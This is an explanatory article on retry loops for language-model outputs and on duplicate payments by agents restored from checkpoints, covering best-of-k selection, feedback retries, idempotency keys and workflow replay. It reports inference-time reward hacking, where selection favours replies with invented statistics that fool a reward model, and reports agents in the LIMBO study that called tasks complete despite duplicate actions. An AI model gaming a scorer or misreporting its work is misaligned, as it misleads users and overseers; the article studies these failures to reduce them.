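For a single task with known p, the formula gives no best number of tries. If a silent error does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, another try is worth pa − c(1 − p)b on average. That value has the same sign on every try, so the program should either keep going or never start. A best number of tries exists because the task's difficulty is unknown. In the half-and-half example with c = 1, the first two tries are worth making and the third is not, since by then about 85% of the tasks without an accepted output are hard ones.

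Stroebl and colleagues also compared models with unlimited tries. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the tests, so some of them could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o. The formula explains part of this, because a lower p raises the share of wrong outputs among those that pass, even if b stays the same. The researchers suspect that weaker models also write more fragile programs that happen to fit the tests, which would raise b. The limit disappears if the check never passes a wrong output. Software that verifies formal mathematical proofs comes close to this, so unlimited resampling is a sensible strategy there.

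Accepting a few wrong outputs can help when a program has a fixed number of calls for many tasks. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) simulated a strategy that keeps trying each problem until an imperfect check accepts an output. It found that when the total number of calls was intermediate, wrong acceptances increased the number of problems actually solved, because they stopped the strategy from using more calls on hard problems. Limiting the number of tries per task has the same benefit, and it leaves a visible failure instead of an unnoticed error.

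### Keeping the highest score

Some programs draw a fixed number of outputs and keep the one with the highest score. The score often comes from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict how people would rate a reply. This selection can move the outputs much further from the model's original distribution.

The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Let u be the share of the model's outputs that score below a given output. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of k draws it has density k × u^(k − 1), because any of the k draws could be the best and the other k − 1 must score lower. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the selected outputs. Since the average of log u for the best of k is −1/k, it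 comes to

log k − (k − 1)/k,

assuming that no two outputs have equal scores. With natural logarithms this is 0.19 for k = 2, 0.81 for k = 5, 1.84 for k = 16 and 3.6 for k = 100.

If a yes-or-no check always gives the same verdict on the same output, the accepted outputs diverge from the original distribution by log(1/s), however many tries the loop allows. That is 0.39 and 1.43 in the two worked examples. Picking the highest score has no such limit, so each doubling of k shifts the selection further toward outputs the model would rarely write.

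This goes wrong when the score is inaccurate. Suppose one reply in 50 contains a trick, such as a confident invented statistic, that the reward model always scores above ordinary replies. The chance that at least one such reply is among the candidates, and therefore wins, is 8% with 4 draws, 28% with 16 and 73% with 64. The improvement among ordinary replies slows as k grows, so past some point a larger k makes the chosen reply worse on average. The check in a yes-or-no loop may pass the trick too, but only in proportion to how often the model writes it.

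Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated the effect in 2022, using a large reward model in place of human judgement and smaller ones that imitated it. As selection became stronger, scores from the large model rose and then fell. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same rise and fall for best-of-k and proposes a pessimistic correction that leaves the reward model unchanged. It reports that averaging several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines the effect as a fall in the true reward, beyond some threshold of selection, while the measured reward and the KL divergence keep rising.

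Selection can also fail because the loop can't identify a correct answer among the candidates. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) drew up to 500 programs per task from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and chose among them with CodeT, which uses tests the model writes itself. About 80% of BigCodeBench programming tasks had at least one correct candidate, but CodeT picked a correct one for only 54.7%. Perfect use of the same test results would have reached 61.7%, so most of the gap came from tests that didn't distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. The 80% figure is pass@k. It measures what the model can produce, and a loop without the benchmark's hidden tests will solve fewer tasks.

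### Timeouts, rate limits and refusals

A timeout also affects which outputs a program keeps. Suppose that 70% of a model's replies finish in time and 60% of those are right, while the slower 30% would be right 85% of the time because the model reasons for longer. Waiting for every reply would give an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 67.5%. A program that retries after each timeout accepts only fast replies, so its accuracy is 60%.

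This timeout is a very poor check. It passes 62% of the right replies (a in the acceptance formula) and 86% of the wrong ones (b), so the replies it accepts are right less often than replies overall. Retrying is still better than giving up, which would leave the user with a right answer only 42% of the time. If the timeouts fall mostly on careful replies, as the experiments on reasoning models described earlier suggest, a longer limit is the better fix.

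A rate-limit error comes before the model has written anything, so retrying after one doesn't select among outputs. In this case a equals b, and the formula reduces to p. Pydantic provides a retry rule for these errors that reads the waiting time from the server's response, waits that long, and sends the same request again. The library handles these retries below the agent, and the agent's conversation history doesn't change.

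Claude's automatic switch to a substitute model after a safety refusal is a retry that depends on content. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, only a refusal triggers it, and rate limits and server errors are returned to the customer as usual. A classifier can stop a reply partway through, so the switch may depend on what the first model wrote, and the same request sent twice could be finished by different models. The substitute continues the partial text only when the reply is streamed, and otherwise starts from the beginning.

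After a refusal, later requests in that conversation go straight to the substitute for about an hour, although Anthropic does not guarantee this. If the substitute has reached its own rate limit, the customer gets the refusal instead, so the outcome also depends on load. The response names the model that answered, which matters when measuring a model's abilities on sensitive topics because the score may partly reflect the substitute's abilities. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) testing software, supports the same option and records which model produced each reply, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

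### Redrawing or sending the error back

All of these loops depend on the model giving a different output on the next try. A deterministic model would repeat its mistake, as the small agents described earlier did with their failed tool calls. While preparing an experiment for *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) found that the model returned a byte-identical program on every retry at temperature zero, so Verma raised the temperature to 0.8 for the retries.

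Validation libraries change the retry in another way, by adding the error to the prompt. Recent experiments conflict on whether this works better than retrying with the same prompt. Verma gave three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder 378 short Python tasks and allowed up to eight retries. The table shows the share of tasks solved with each type of retry prompt.

| Retry prompt | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
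| The original task only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Also the failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Also the failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The notice that the program was wrong serves as a placebo because it gives no details. The real test output did not reliably beat the placebo, and the two smaller models did best when they didn't see their failed program. Verma attributes this to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program returned a nearly identical one on 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for plain redraws. Adding solutions to other tasks to the prompt had no effect, so prompt length was probably not the cause. Seeing the failed program hurt the weakest models most, and their first attempts were the least worth keeping.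 Feedback raised the smallest model's score by 12.2 points compared with no retry, but that gain came from trying again. Without the plain redraw for comparison, it would have looked like an effect of the feedback.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) reports more favourable results for feedback with larger models. Given five attempts per problem on HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B did better with independent redraws (79.9% against 76.8%). Feedback did better for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% against 86.0%), and the two methods tied for Qwen3 32B. Feedback also used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. Models eventually fixed about 77% of undefined-name errors but only about 45% of programs that ran and gave the wrong result.

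The comparison is less controlled than Verma's, because the feedback runs used temperature zero and the redraws used 0.8. The differences are also small for results from single runs. When Arimbur repeated the 70B model's first attempt at temperature zero, its score ranged from 81.1% to 84.1%, a 3-point spread that is wider than the 2.4-point difference between the two methods.

Rykhtik used the same temperature for both methods and allowed one retry. Ornith finished at 59.7% with a redraw and 52.8% with feedback, and Gemma finished at 62.5% with a redraw and 63.9% with feedback. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Of the three experiments, only this one used one set of tests to decide when to stop retrying and another to grade the result, so only it can show silent errors.

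*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) tested which parts of feedback help when a model retries. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote programs to control a simulated robot arm, and the simulator reset the scene before each retry. Starting from 252 failed programs and allowing five retries, plain redraws recovered 68.3%. Adding short instructions matched to the failure, such as telling the model to lift the object after grasping it, recovered 85.3%. But instructions written for a different kind of failure recovered 86.1%, and so did one fixed set of instructions for each task. The model seems to have benefited from advice about the task, but diagnosing the failure brought no detectable gain.

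If so, the advice could go in the first prompt. On 700 new scenes, the fixed instructions raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%, although the researchers also changed the wording of the request. When they showed the model its failed program and asked for an edit, it recovered only 21.4%, which fits Verma's account of anchoring. Advice can also do harm. On a task that required gripping a nut by its rim, the standard instruction to grasp the centre cut recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%.

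The results agree better than they first appear to. Small models do worse when they see their own failed attempt, stronger ones can sometimes use it, and useful instructions help whether or not the model sees the failure. An agent that keeps its whole conversation sees its failed attempt by default. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) argues that this contaminates later attempts. It cites a coding agent that solved 76.1% of tasks in one attempt and 81.2% in three consecutive attempts, where independent attempts with equal chances would have reached 98.6%. Differences in difficulty between tasks could explain that gap just as well. The same paper reports a larger gap, 49.5% against a predicted 86.7%, for another agent whose five attempts all started fresh.

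These experiments concern programs and robots, whereas validation libraries mostly check format. An error message about a missing bracket is more specific than a failed test, so feedback may well help more with format, provided the message identifies the real problem. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) tested schemas on nine models and found that 354 of 1,101 retry messages did not identify it. In these cases, the model had wrapped its data in formatting marks that the parser couldn't read, and the data also broke the schema, usually a length limit. The message included only the parsing error. Nearly all of these cases came from Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing the marks before validation would put the schema violation in the message, but the researchers didn't test whether this reduces retries.

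Feedback can also raise b, because it tells the model what will pass the check. Suppose a program extracts delivery dates from emails and the schema requires a date. If an email doesn't mention one, the model may correctly leave the field empty, and the check rejects the reply. The next prompt contains the rejected reply, a message that the date is missing, and an instruction to fix the error. An invented date such as "Monday" would then pass. Redrawing from the original prompt carries some of the same risk, but there the model would have to invent a date without being told that one is missing. The remedy is to change the schema so that an empty date is valid. Pydantic likewise advises accepting an empty reply from agents that finish their work in a tool call and have nothing left to write, since requiring text would push the model to produce filler.

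## A payment made twice after an agent is restored from a checkpoint

A program can safely discard a bad output only if nothing has acted on it. An agent with access to a bank account acts on its model's outputs as it goes, and restarting the agent does not reverse a payment. Suppose the agent crashes after making a payment, and its framework (the software that runs its steps) restarts it from a checkpoint, a state saved before the payment. The model then writes the payment request again. The bank can recognise the repeat by its idempotency key, an identifier sent with the request, only if both requests have the same key.

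### How Bob gets 1,000 dollars

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send 500 dollars to Bob. The agent generates a UUID, a number with 32 hexadecimal digits, as the transfer's reference number. Two random UUIDs practically never match. The bank makes the transfer. The agent then asks another service to confirm the receipt, and a malformed reply crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from just before the transfer.

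The restored agent has no record of having paid, so it requests the transfer again with a new UUID. The bank looks for that UUID among the transfers it has already made, finds no match and pays. Bob now has 1,000 dollars, and the bank has recorded two ordinary transfers with different references.

Ordinary sampling is enough to explain the changed reference, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to rounding on GPUs. Even if resampling had a 90% chance of repeating each digit of the UUID, all 32 would match only about 3% of the time. A deterministic server would reproduce the UUID, but only if the restored conversation matched the original exactly and the model wrote the digits itself instead of calling a program to generate them.

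A test of this example ran Claude Code with Qwen3-32B against a simulated bank that used UUIDs to detect duplicate payments. The bank paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. Ten trials is a small sample, since a true rate of 70% would give ten out of ten about 3% of the time. None of the trials had the restored agent keep its original UUID, which would have tested directly whether the new UUID caused the second payment. The bank's design leaves little room for another cause, though.

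The paper is a preprint that tested one mid-sized model on simulated services. That evidence is too limited to support its conclusion that agents "inevitably" produce different calls after a restore. But a stronger model would have no record of the old reference either, so it would do better only if it happened to check the account's history before paying.

Zheng and colleagues also counted at least 45 issue reports about side effects of tool calls across 12 agent frameworks. CrewAI users reported emails sent twice, and users of n8n, a workflow tool, reported repeated charges after retries. According to the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit, rewinding an agent can't undo its effects on other systems. The counts are a poor guide to which framework is worst, because popular ones attract more reports. Some reports describe different faults, such as an undo in the code editor Cursor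 that reverted the work of unrelated agents. The researchers found no framework that guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

### The framework repeats the step

Part of the problem has nothing to do with language models. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five frameworks with deterministic functions in place of a model. In one test of LangGraph 1.2.9, Khan killed the process after a step had finished and the framework had saved its result. After the restart, LangGraph ran the step again, although its documentation says that successful steps don't run twice. When LangGraph paused for a person's approval and then continued, it did not repeat finished work.

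CrewAI 1.15.2 also repeated completed steps after a restore, contrary to its documentation. LlamaIndex Workflows repeats whatever a step did before a pause, but its documentation tells programmers to make that work safe to repeat. A programmer who moves an agent from one framework to another gets no warning that the rules for repeating work have changed.

Duplicates can also happen without a crash. Khan had several processes resume the same paused LangGraph approval at once, and in 36 of 40 test configurations every process carried out the approved action.

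Khan's functions would send the same request each time, so a bank that checked keys would pay only once. Bob's second payment happened only because the framework ran the step again and the key changed. Someone building on an existing framework may not be able to prevent the rerun, but they can control the key.

### Where the key comes from

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) reports that the payment company Stripe returns the result of the original charge when a request repeats an earlier key with the same details, and rejects the request if the details differ. Protection against a second charge therefore depends on who creates the key and when.

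The simplest option is to let the model write the key. If the model's first request is still in the conversation, it can copy the key from there. After a restore, the conversation ends before the key, so the model has to make one up again. A descriptive key is more likely to recur than a random one. In one of Li's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 used "lumen-7.11.2-announce-mastodon" for a post announcing a software release. But the model could easily put the words in a different order the second time, and the service would treat that as a new key.

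Another option is to compute the key from the request with a hash, a function that always gives the same short code for the same text. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, hash the agent's identifier, the type of action, the content of the request and the period in which it falls. If the model first described Bob's payment as "Rent for May" and the restored model writes "May rent", the hash is different and the bank pays again. The key also changes if the retry falls in a new period. If each period lasts an hour, a request that the model writes again five minutes later has a 1 in 12 chance of falling in the next one.

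*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) avoids the wording problem by computing the key from selected fields only. By default, a request that produces the same key within 24 hours gets the stored result of the first. If the fields are the recipient and the amount, the restored agent gets the original receipt and Bob is paid his 500 dollars only once.

The same rule can block a payment that the user wants. If the user owes Bob 500 dollars for rent and another 500 for a sofa, and the agent makes both transfers on the same day, the second returns the receipt from the first. The agent reports two payments, but Bob gets only one. Adding the payment's description to the selected fields would separate the two, but a restored agent could then word the description differently and pay again. An agent restored after a weekend would also pay again, because the time limit would have passed. Pan and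 Hou tested their design on 50 tasks and measured success, errors and cost, but not duplicate or wrongly blocked actions.

In the third option, the surrounding program assigns one key to each intended action before the model writes the request. For example, when the user confirms a payment to Bob, the program could create an order with a key and save both outside the agent's checkpoint. The model calls a payment tool with the order number, and the tool attaches the key. The key stays the same however the model words the request and however often the framework restores the agent. If the model changes the amount when it generates the request again, Stripe returns an error instead of making a second payment.

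| Source of the key | Restored model repeats the same request | Restored model words it differently | User wants a second, identical payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | Usually pays twice | Usually pays twice | Pays correctly |
| Hash of the whole request | Pays once | Pays twice | Wrongly blocks it |
| Hash of recipient and amount | Pays once | Pays once | Wrongly blocks it |
| Fixed by the program for each intended action | Pays once | Pays once or returns an error | Pays correctly |

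The table assumes that the restored agent acts within any time limit on the key.

The hard part of the third option is deciding what counts as one intended action. A deterministic program can number its steps, so "order 12, step 4" always refers to the same payment. An agent may take a different route after a restore, as repeated runs of the same coding agent do. Step 4 may then be an email and step 6 the payment. The key has to depend on something outside the model's plan, such as an invoice number or the user's confirmation.

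When an agent decides on its own to make a payment, there may be no invoice or confirmation to base the key on. The framework can instead save the model's payment request, including its key, before sending it, and resend the saved copy after a crash. Workflow engines that record model outputs take this approach.

### Agents that remember the request but not the result

Bob's agent lost all record of the payment. An agent can also have a record of asking the bank to pay but never receive the bank's answer. If the connection times out, the conversation shows the request followed by an error, and the agent has to decide whether to try again.

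Li built LIMBO to study this decision. This test environment simulates six services: billing, email, support tickets, social media, a database and software deployment. The test software injects faults into selected calls, and a ledger records every action that takes effect. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. The study tested nine models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in 25,930 runs, some of them inside commercial agent programs. This study is also a preprint that uses simulated services.

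When a request had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models checked whether the action had taken effect, found that it had, and moved on. Their duplicate rate was 0.5%, compared with 18% for two weaker models. When the server returned a misleading error, the rates rose to 8% for the stronger models and 47% for the weaker ones.

The stronger models did much worse when checking couldn't reveal what had happened. They duplicated the action in 56% of runs in which the original request was still on its way after the timeout. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a LinkedIn post and got a timeout. It listed the account's recent posts, didn't find the new one, published it again, and reported that the task was complete. The first request took effect 90 seconds after it was sent, so the post appeared twice.

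The agent's decision after a timeout also varies randomly between runs. Its first action after the timeout was the same in 82% of pairs of independent runs of the same situation. Whether there was a duplicate varied less, with the runs agreeing 96% of the time in 868 situations that Li ran twice. An agent can check the listing first in one run and wait first in another, and still send the request again in both.

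To test whether the agents could tell a lost request from a lost reply, Li also compared pairs of runs that differed only in whether the request had taken effect. The first actions matched in 87% of those pairs, about as often as when the situation was the same. This is expected, because the timeout looks identical to the agent whether or not the request took effect.

### Why checking before retrying is not enough

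No amount of careful checking would have prevented the double payment described in the LinkedIn post. Li proves this by comparing two cases in which an agent sends a payment request without a key and gets a timeout. In one case the request is lost, and in the other it is delayed and takes effect later.

Suppose the agent always completes a lost payment within ten minutes, and the bank's list of payments is always up to date. If the request is lost, the list stays empty, so the agent must send the payment again within those ten minutes. Now suppose the request is instead delayed and takes effect after eleven minutes. For the first ten minutes, the agent observes exactly what it would if the request had been lost, so it sends the payment again. The original then goes through, and Bob gets paid twice.

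The argument works for any time limit T, because the delay can always be longer. If the list lags by λ, Li's proof requires a delay longer than T + λ. A cleverer checking strategy doesn't help, because an agent that relies only on what it observes must act the same way in both situations until it is too late.

Li states the result for agents that always complete the lost payment, but the argument also applies to language models, whose behavior is random. If an agent resends the payment in 80% of runs when the original is lost, it also resends it in 80% of runs when the original is only slow. The agent can make fewer duplicate payments only by also resending fewer lost ones.

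An agent that doesn't know whether a request took effect can ask someone with better information. LIMBO includes a simulated operator who can see whether the request took effect and replies after 15 simulated minutes. GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% of the delayed requests, while the other strong models duplicated 46% to 72%, and in at least one run Astra asked the operator instead of guessing. Giving agents a way to check past actions can even increase duplicates. When a service had no way to look up past actions, strong models asked the operator in 87% of runs with a fault and duplicated the action in 13%. When there was a listing to check, the duplicate rate was around 30%.

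A program that checks on the agent's behalf faces the same limit. Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper confirms that an action hasn't taken effect before retrying it, but they acknowledge that a small window for duplicates remains if the service doesn't accept keys. The size of that window depends on how long requests can stay in flight. Li tried a wrapper of this kind, and it barely changed the duplicate rates of three stronger models. A more elaborate version told the model that the wrapper would verify before any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator less often and resent the request more often, and its duplicate rate for delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

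If the service guarantees a maximum delay, the agent can wait that long before checking. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a wrapper that waited two minutes achieved exactly-once success (every required action happened once and nothing else was damaged) in 99% of runs. But few services document a maximum delay. When Li drew delays at random from between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting was slow and still failed often.

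| Approach, with unpredictable delays | Runs with exactly-once success | Average simulated time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys available for every action | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

A key avoids the dilemma because the agent doesn't have to find out what happened to the original request. It can resend the request with the same key until it gets a reply. If the original arrives late, the service recognises the key and does nothing. The service must store keys for at least as long as a request can be delayed.

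### What happened when every service accepted keys

In LIMBO's standard setup, only billing and one social media platform accepted keys. Li then made keys available for every action that was unsafe to repeat and changed nothing else. Agents attached a key in 98% of runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The table gives the rates for four models, three strong and one weaker.

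| What happened to the request | Duplicates, standard setup | Duplicates, keys available everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| It took effect, but the server reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| It took effect after the timeout | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch took effect | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

The last row shows why agents need to attach a key in advance. If the network delivers a request twice, the agent gets a normal success message and has no reason to investigate. Only a key already on the request can prevent the duplicate.

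Li also looked at how agents used keys when they retried a delayed request. In 432 cases the retry carried the original key, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those produced a duplicate. In the remaining two cases, the model made a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but duplicates are expected here because a service treats a request with a new key as a new request.

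These figures are weak evidence about restored agents, because no agent in LIMBO restarted from a checkpoint. The models reused their keys so reliably because the first request was still in the conversation. Li suggests, but did not test, having the surrounding program keep one key for each intended action and overwrite any different key that the model supplies on a retry. That would work both within a conversation and after a restore, as long as the program stores the key where a restore can't erase it.

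Li registered the main hypotheses in advance, but later added the experiments with keys everywhere and with waiting, and calls them exploratory. The gains are large enough that this matters little for the main conclusion. The duplicate rates may be lower than in everyday use, because every task told the agent to do each action exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six models, duplicates from delayed requests rose from 58% to 71%.

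### Retries that the model never sees

Many client libraries silently retry calls, which is more dangerous for tool calls than for model calls because a retried tool call can make a second payment.

Li tested a layer that silently retried tool calls up to three times after timeouts, server errors and rate limits, much like common library defaults. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. When a payment went through but the reply was lost, the layer sent the payment again before the model could check. The best models lost their main advantage, which was checking before retrying. GPT-6 Sol's success rate fell from 79% to 51%, and the rate for the weakest of the four models fell from 59% to 48%.

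One advantage of a silent retry over a retry by the model is that it sends an exact copy of the request, including any key. If every action has a key, a silent retry should therefore be safer than asking the model to write the request again, though Li did not test that combination. Without keys, the only safe default is to return the error to the model or to a person.

A person who reads the agent's report usually won't learn about the duplicate. Li's main experiment produced 1,279 runs with at least one duplicate, and in 90% of them the agent reported that the task was complete. In 80%, it also listed no action as uncertain. Some of those agents couldn't have known, because the original request arrived after they had checked. To find double payments, a company has to compare its records of intended payments with the bank's records of actual ones.

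### Replaying or forking at the tool

Many services don't accept keys, so the software around the agent has to prevent the repeated call. Zheng and colleagues propose a layer, also called ACRFence, between the agent and its tools. It would log every irreversible call with its arguments and result. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log. It would ignore details that normally change between attempts, such as reference numbers and timestamps, and focus on those that express the purpose, such as the amount and the recipient.

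If the new call matches an old one, the layer returns the recorded result without contacting the service. In Bob's case, the second request has a new UUID but the same amount and recipient, so the agent gets the receipt for the first transfer and continues. If the restored model tries to pay someone else, the layer blocks the call, shows the agent what it did before, and requires an explicit fork, a new branch of the run with its own identifier. The restored agent may have a good reason to act differently, but it must know that the first payment went through.

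Zheng and colleagues have not built this. They note that the model that compares the calls can misclassify them, and they have not measured its accuracy. Its output is also sampled, so it could classify the same pair of calls as a match on one restore and as a new payment on the next. If the agent crashes after sending a request but before the layer logs the result, the log contains a payment that may or may not have happened, the same uncertainty an agent faces after a timeout.

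The comparison also can't distinguish a repeated payment from a second payment that the user wants. Khan proves a general version of this for frameworks that pause for a person's answer. If someone sends the same answer to the same checkpoint twice, the second message may be an accidental duplicate, which the framework should ignore, or a request for a new branch, which it should carry out. The framework has to treat identical messages the same way, and even if it guesses at random, it will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations. The only solution is a marker that distinguishes a duplicate from a request for a new branch. For payments, a key fixed for each intended action can serve as that marker.

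In LangGraph, Khan answered the same approval request twice from the same checkpoint, first with yes and then with no. LangGraph saved the second answer but carried on with the first, so a person who went back to refuse a payment would have got the result of approving it. Without a clear marker to distinguish a changed answer from a repeat, treating every repeat as a duplicate prevents double payments but ignores people who change their minds.

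Other systems try to avoid the problem by delaying irreversible actions. *Cordon* (2026) applies an agent's local changes to a temporary copy and queues outgoing actions until it has checked the task as a whole. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) holds irreversible actions until no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. If an agent crashes while its payment is in the queue, the system can discard the payment and let the restored agent start again. The new request can have any reference number, because the bank never received the first request. This depends on the system classifying actions correctly, since a payment it treats as reversible goes out immediately.

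Delaying Bob's payment would not have helped, because the agent needed a receipt, and the receipt service can confirm a payment only after it has gone out. The framework would have to release the transfer and save a new checkpoint before asking for the receipt. If the reply was malformed, the framework would then restore the agent to a state in which Bob had already been paid. If the agent crashed between the transfer and the new checkpoint, it would still return to the old state and need the original key.

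## A workflow engine that replays recorded model outputs

Bob received two payments because the restored agent had the model write the payment request a second time. If a program saves each model reply as it arrives, it can read the reply back after a crash instead of generating a new one. Workflow engines, which run multi-step jobs and resume them after crashes, work this way. The method comes from distributed systems research that predates language models.

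### Recovering a program from its log

*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes two ways to restart a crashed computation without losing all its work. Checkpoint-based recovery resumes from a saved state. Log-based recovery also records every unpredictable event as it happens.

Logging relies on what the survey calls the piecewise deterministic assumption, which is that a program's execution is a series of deterministic stretches, each starting with an event the program can't predict, such as the arrival of a message. The system saves whatever it needs to repeat each event exactly. After a crash, it restarts the program and replays the saved events in their original order. This restores the program's earlier state, but only up to the first event the system failed to save.

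An agent fits this description well. Ordinary code builds the prompt, parses the reply and picks the tool to run, and the model's reply is the unpredictable event. When the model sits behind an API, the reply arrives as a message, which is the kind of event the earliest logging systems handled. Replay doesn't compute the reply again, so the order in which a GPU adds numbers no longer matters. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of systems with several cooperating agents, describes a replay method that requires fixed code, deterministic steps between events, and a record of every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision, but not a deterministic model.

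Recovery from checkpoints alone guarantees less than replay does. Elnozahy and colleagues require only that the program reach a state that could have occurred without a failure, even if it never did. Calling the model again meets this standard as long as nobody has acted on the lost reply.

The survey's examples of outside actions that can't be undone are a printer, which can't take back a character, and a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has dispensed. A system must therefore make sure it can recover its current state before it sends anything outside. The survey calls this the output commit problem. For an agent, this means saving the model's reply before running any tool call in it.

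Systems differ in how strictly they apply the rule. Pessimistic logging saves each event before it can affect anything. Optimistic logging lets the program continue before its events are saved, so after a crash the system has to undo whatever depended on events it lost. According to the survey, the main drawback of pessimistic logging is that waiting for storage slows the program down. This delay matters much less for agents, because a database write usually takes milliseconds and a model reply takes seconds.

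### A crash at the fourth step

Temporal, a widely used workflow engine, splits a program into a deterministic part, called the workflow, and functions called activities, which handle anything that deals with the outside world. Processes called workers run both, and a separate service records what happened in a database log called the event history. In Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration*, the agent's loop runs in the workflow and every model call runs as an activity.

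Bob's payment takes five steps in this arrangement. Suppose the payment and receipt tools are also activities, and the worker crashes during step 4.

| Step | In the event history at the crash | After the restart |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model requests a transfer of 500 dollars, with a new UUID | Prompt and reply | Read back |
| 2. Payment tool sends the transfer | Request and the bank's confirmation | Read back |
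| 3. Model requests a receipt | Prompt and reply | Read back |
| 4. Receipt tool contacts the receipt service | Request, but no result | Run again with the same request |
| 5. Model reports to the user | Nothing | Run for the first time |

The service cannot directly detect that a worker has died during an activity. According to Temporal's *Activity Execution*, it relies on the activity's time limit. When the limit passes without a result, the service can assign step 4 to another worker.

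A worker also has to rebuild the agent's memory, which was lost when the process crashed. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* explains that the worker fetches the event history and runs the workflow code again from the first line, with the original input. When the code requests the model call in step 1, the worker finds the matching entry and returns the stored reply without contacting the model. It does the same for steps 2 and 3, so the rebuilt conversation contains the original UUID and the bank's confirmation. After the worker reaches the end of the history, it sends real requests.

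Bob gets 500 dollars. If the crash had come during step 2, Temporal would have sent the transfer again with the same UUID from the history, so a bank that checks references would have recognised the duplicate.

This protects only the work that runs as activities. In the OpenAI integration, a programmer can also define a tool as a plain function, which runs inside the workflow. Replay runs workflow code again, so a payment made from a plain function would be repeated on every replay. Temporal tells programmers to keep network, database and file access out of these tools, and they have to follow this rule for each tool they add.

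### Why the code around the model must be deterministic

During replay, the worker compares the sequence of requests the workflow makes with the sequence in the history. Temporal's walkthrough includes a workflow that fails this comparison. It imports sales data, draws a random number up to 100, waits four hours if the number is 50 or more, and then produces a report. The first run draws 84, so the history contains a timer. The replay draws 14, skips the wait and requests the report at the point where the history has the timer. The worker can't match the request to the timer, so replay stops.

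Temporal treats this as a transient failure by default and keeps retrying. In this example, a later replay has about an even chance of drawing 50 or more and getting past the timer, which would hide the bug. The right fix is to draw the number in an activity, so that the history contains it. Mistral, a model developer with its own workflow engine, gives the same instruction and adds that workflow code must not read the current time directly.

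Agent prompts often include the date. If the workflow reads the clock while building a prompt, a replay after midnight pairs the new date with a reply the model wrote the day before. The replayed request may still match the recorded one, and the agent then continues from a conversation that never took place. A software update between the crash and the restart can cause the same problem if it changes the agent's instructions. This is most likely when an agent has waited a long time, such as a week for someone's approval.

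*LogAct* (2026), which proposes a shared log for agents, objects that engines such as Temporal assume a predefined control flow and a known way to undo each action, whereas an agent decides its next step as it goes. The objection about control flow seems too strong, because an agent's loop is a short, fixed piece of code, and once the model's replies are in the log, the path through it is fixed too. The objection about undoing actions is right, because replay can rebuild what the agent knew but can't reverse a transfer to the wrong person. An agent free to run any command will also do things that nobody has written an undo for.

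In a long conversation, the history grows with every turn and can reach Temporal's size limit. The workflow then has to start a fresh run with the conversation as its input. This is a checkpoint in the older sense used for logging systems, which took checkpoints for a similar reason, to limit how much they had to replay.

### Frameworks that save between steps

LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves the agent's state between steps, which it calls nodes. LangChain's documentation page *Durable execution* says that a stopped program restarts at the beginning of the node where it stopped, not at the same line of code. With another of LangGraph's programming interfaces, it restarts at the beginning of the whole program. Earlier, the page describes the feature as letting a program resume exactly where it left off.

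How much work the agent repeats therefore depends on where the programmer drew the boundaries between nodes. If each of Bob's five steps is its own node, a crash at step 4 repeats only step 4. If one node contains the whole loop, the model writes the transfer again with a new UUID. LangChain recommends wrapping each unpredictable or irreversible operation in a "task", which serves the same purpose inside a node as an activity does in Temporal. LangGraph saves the results of finished tasks and reads them back when the node runs again.

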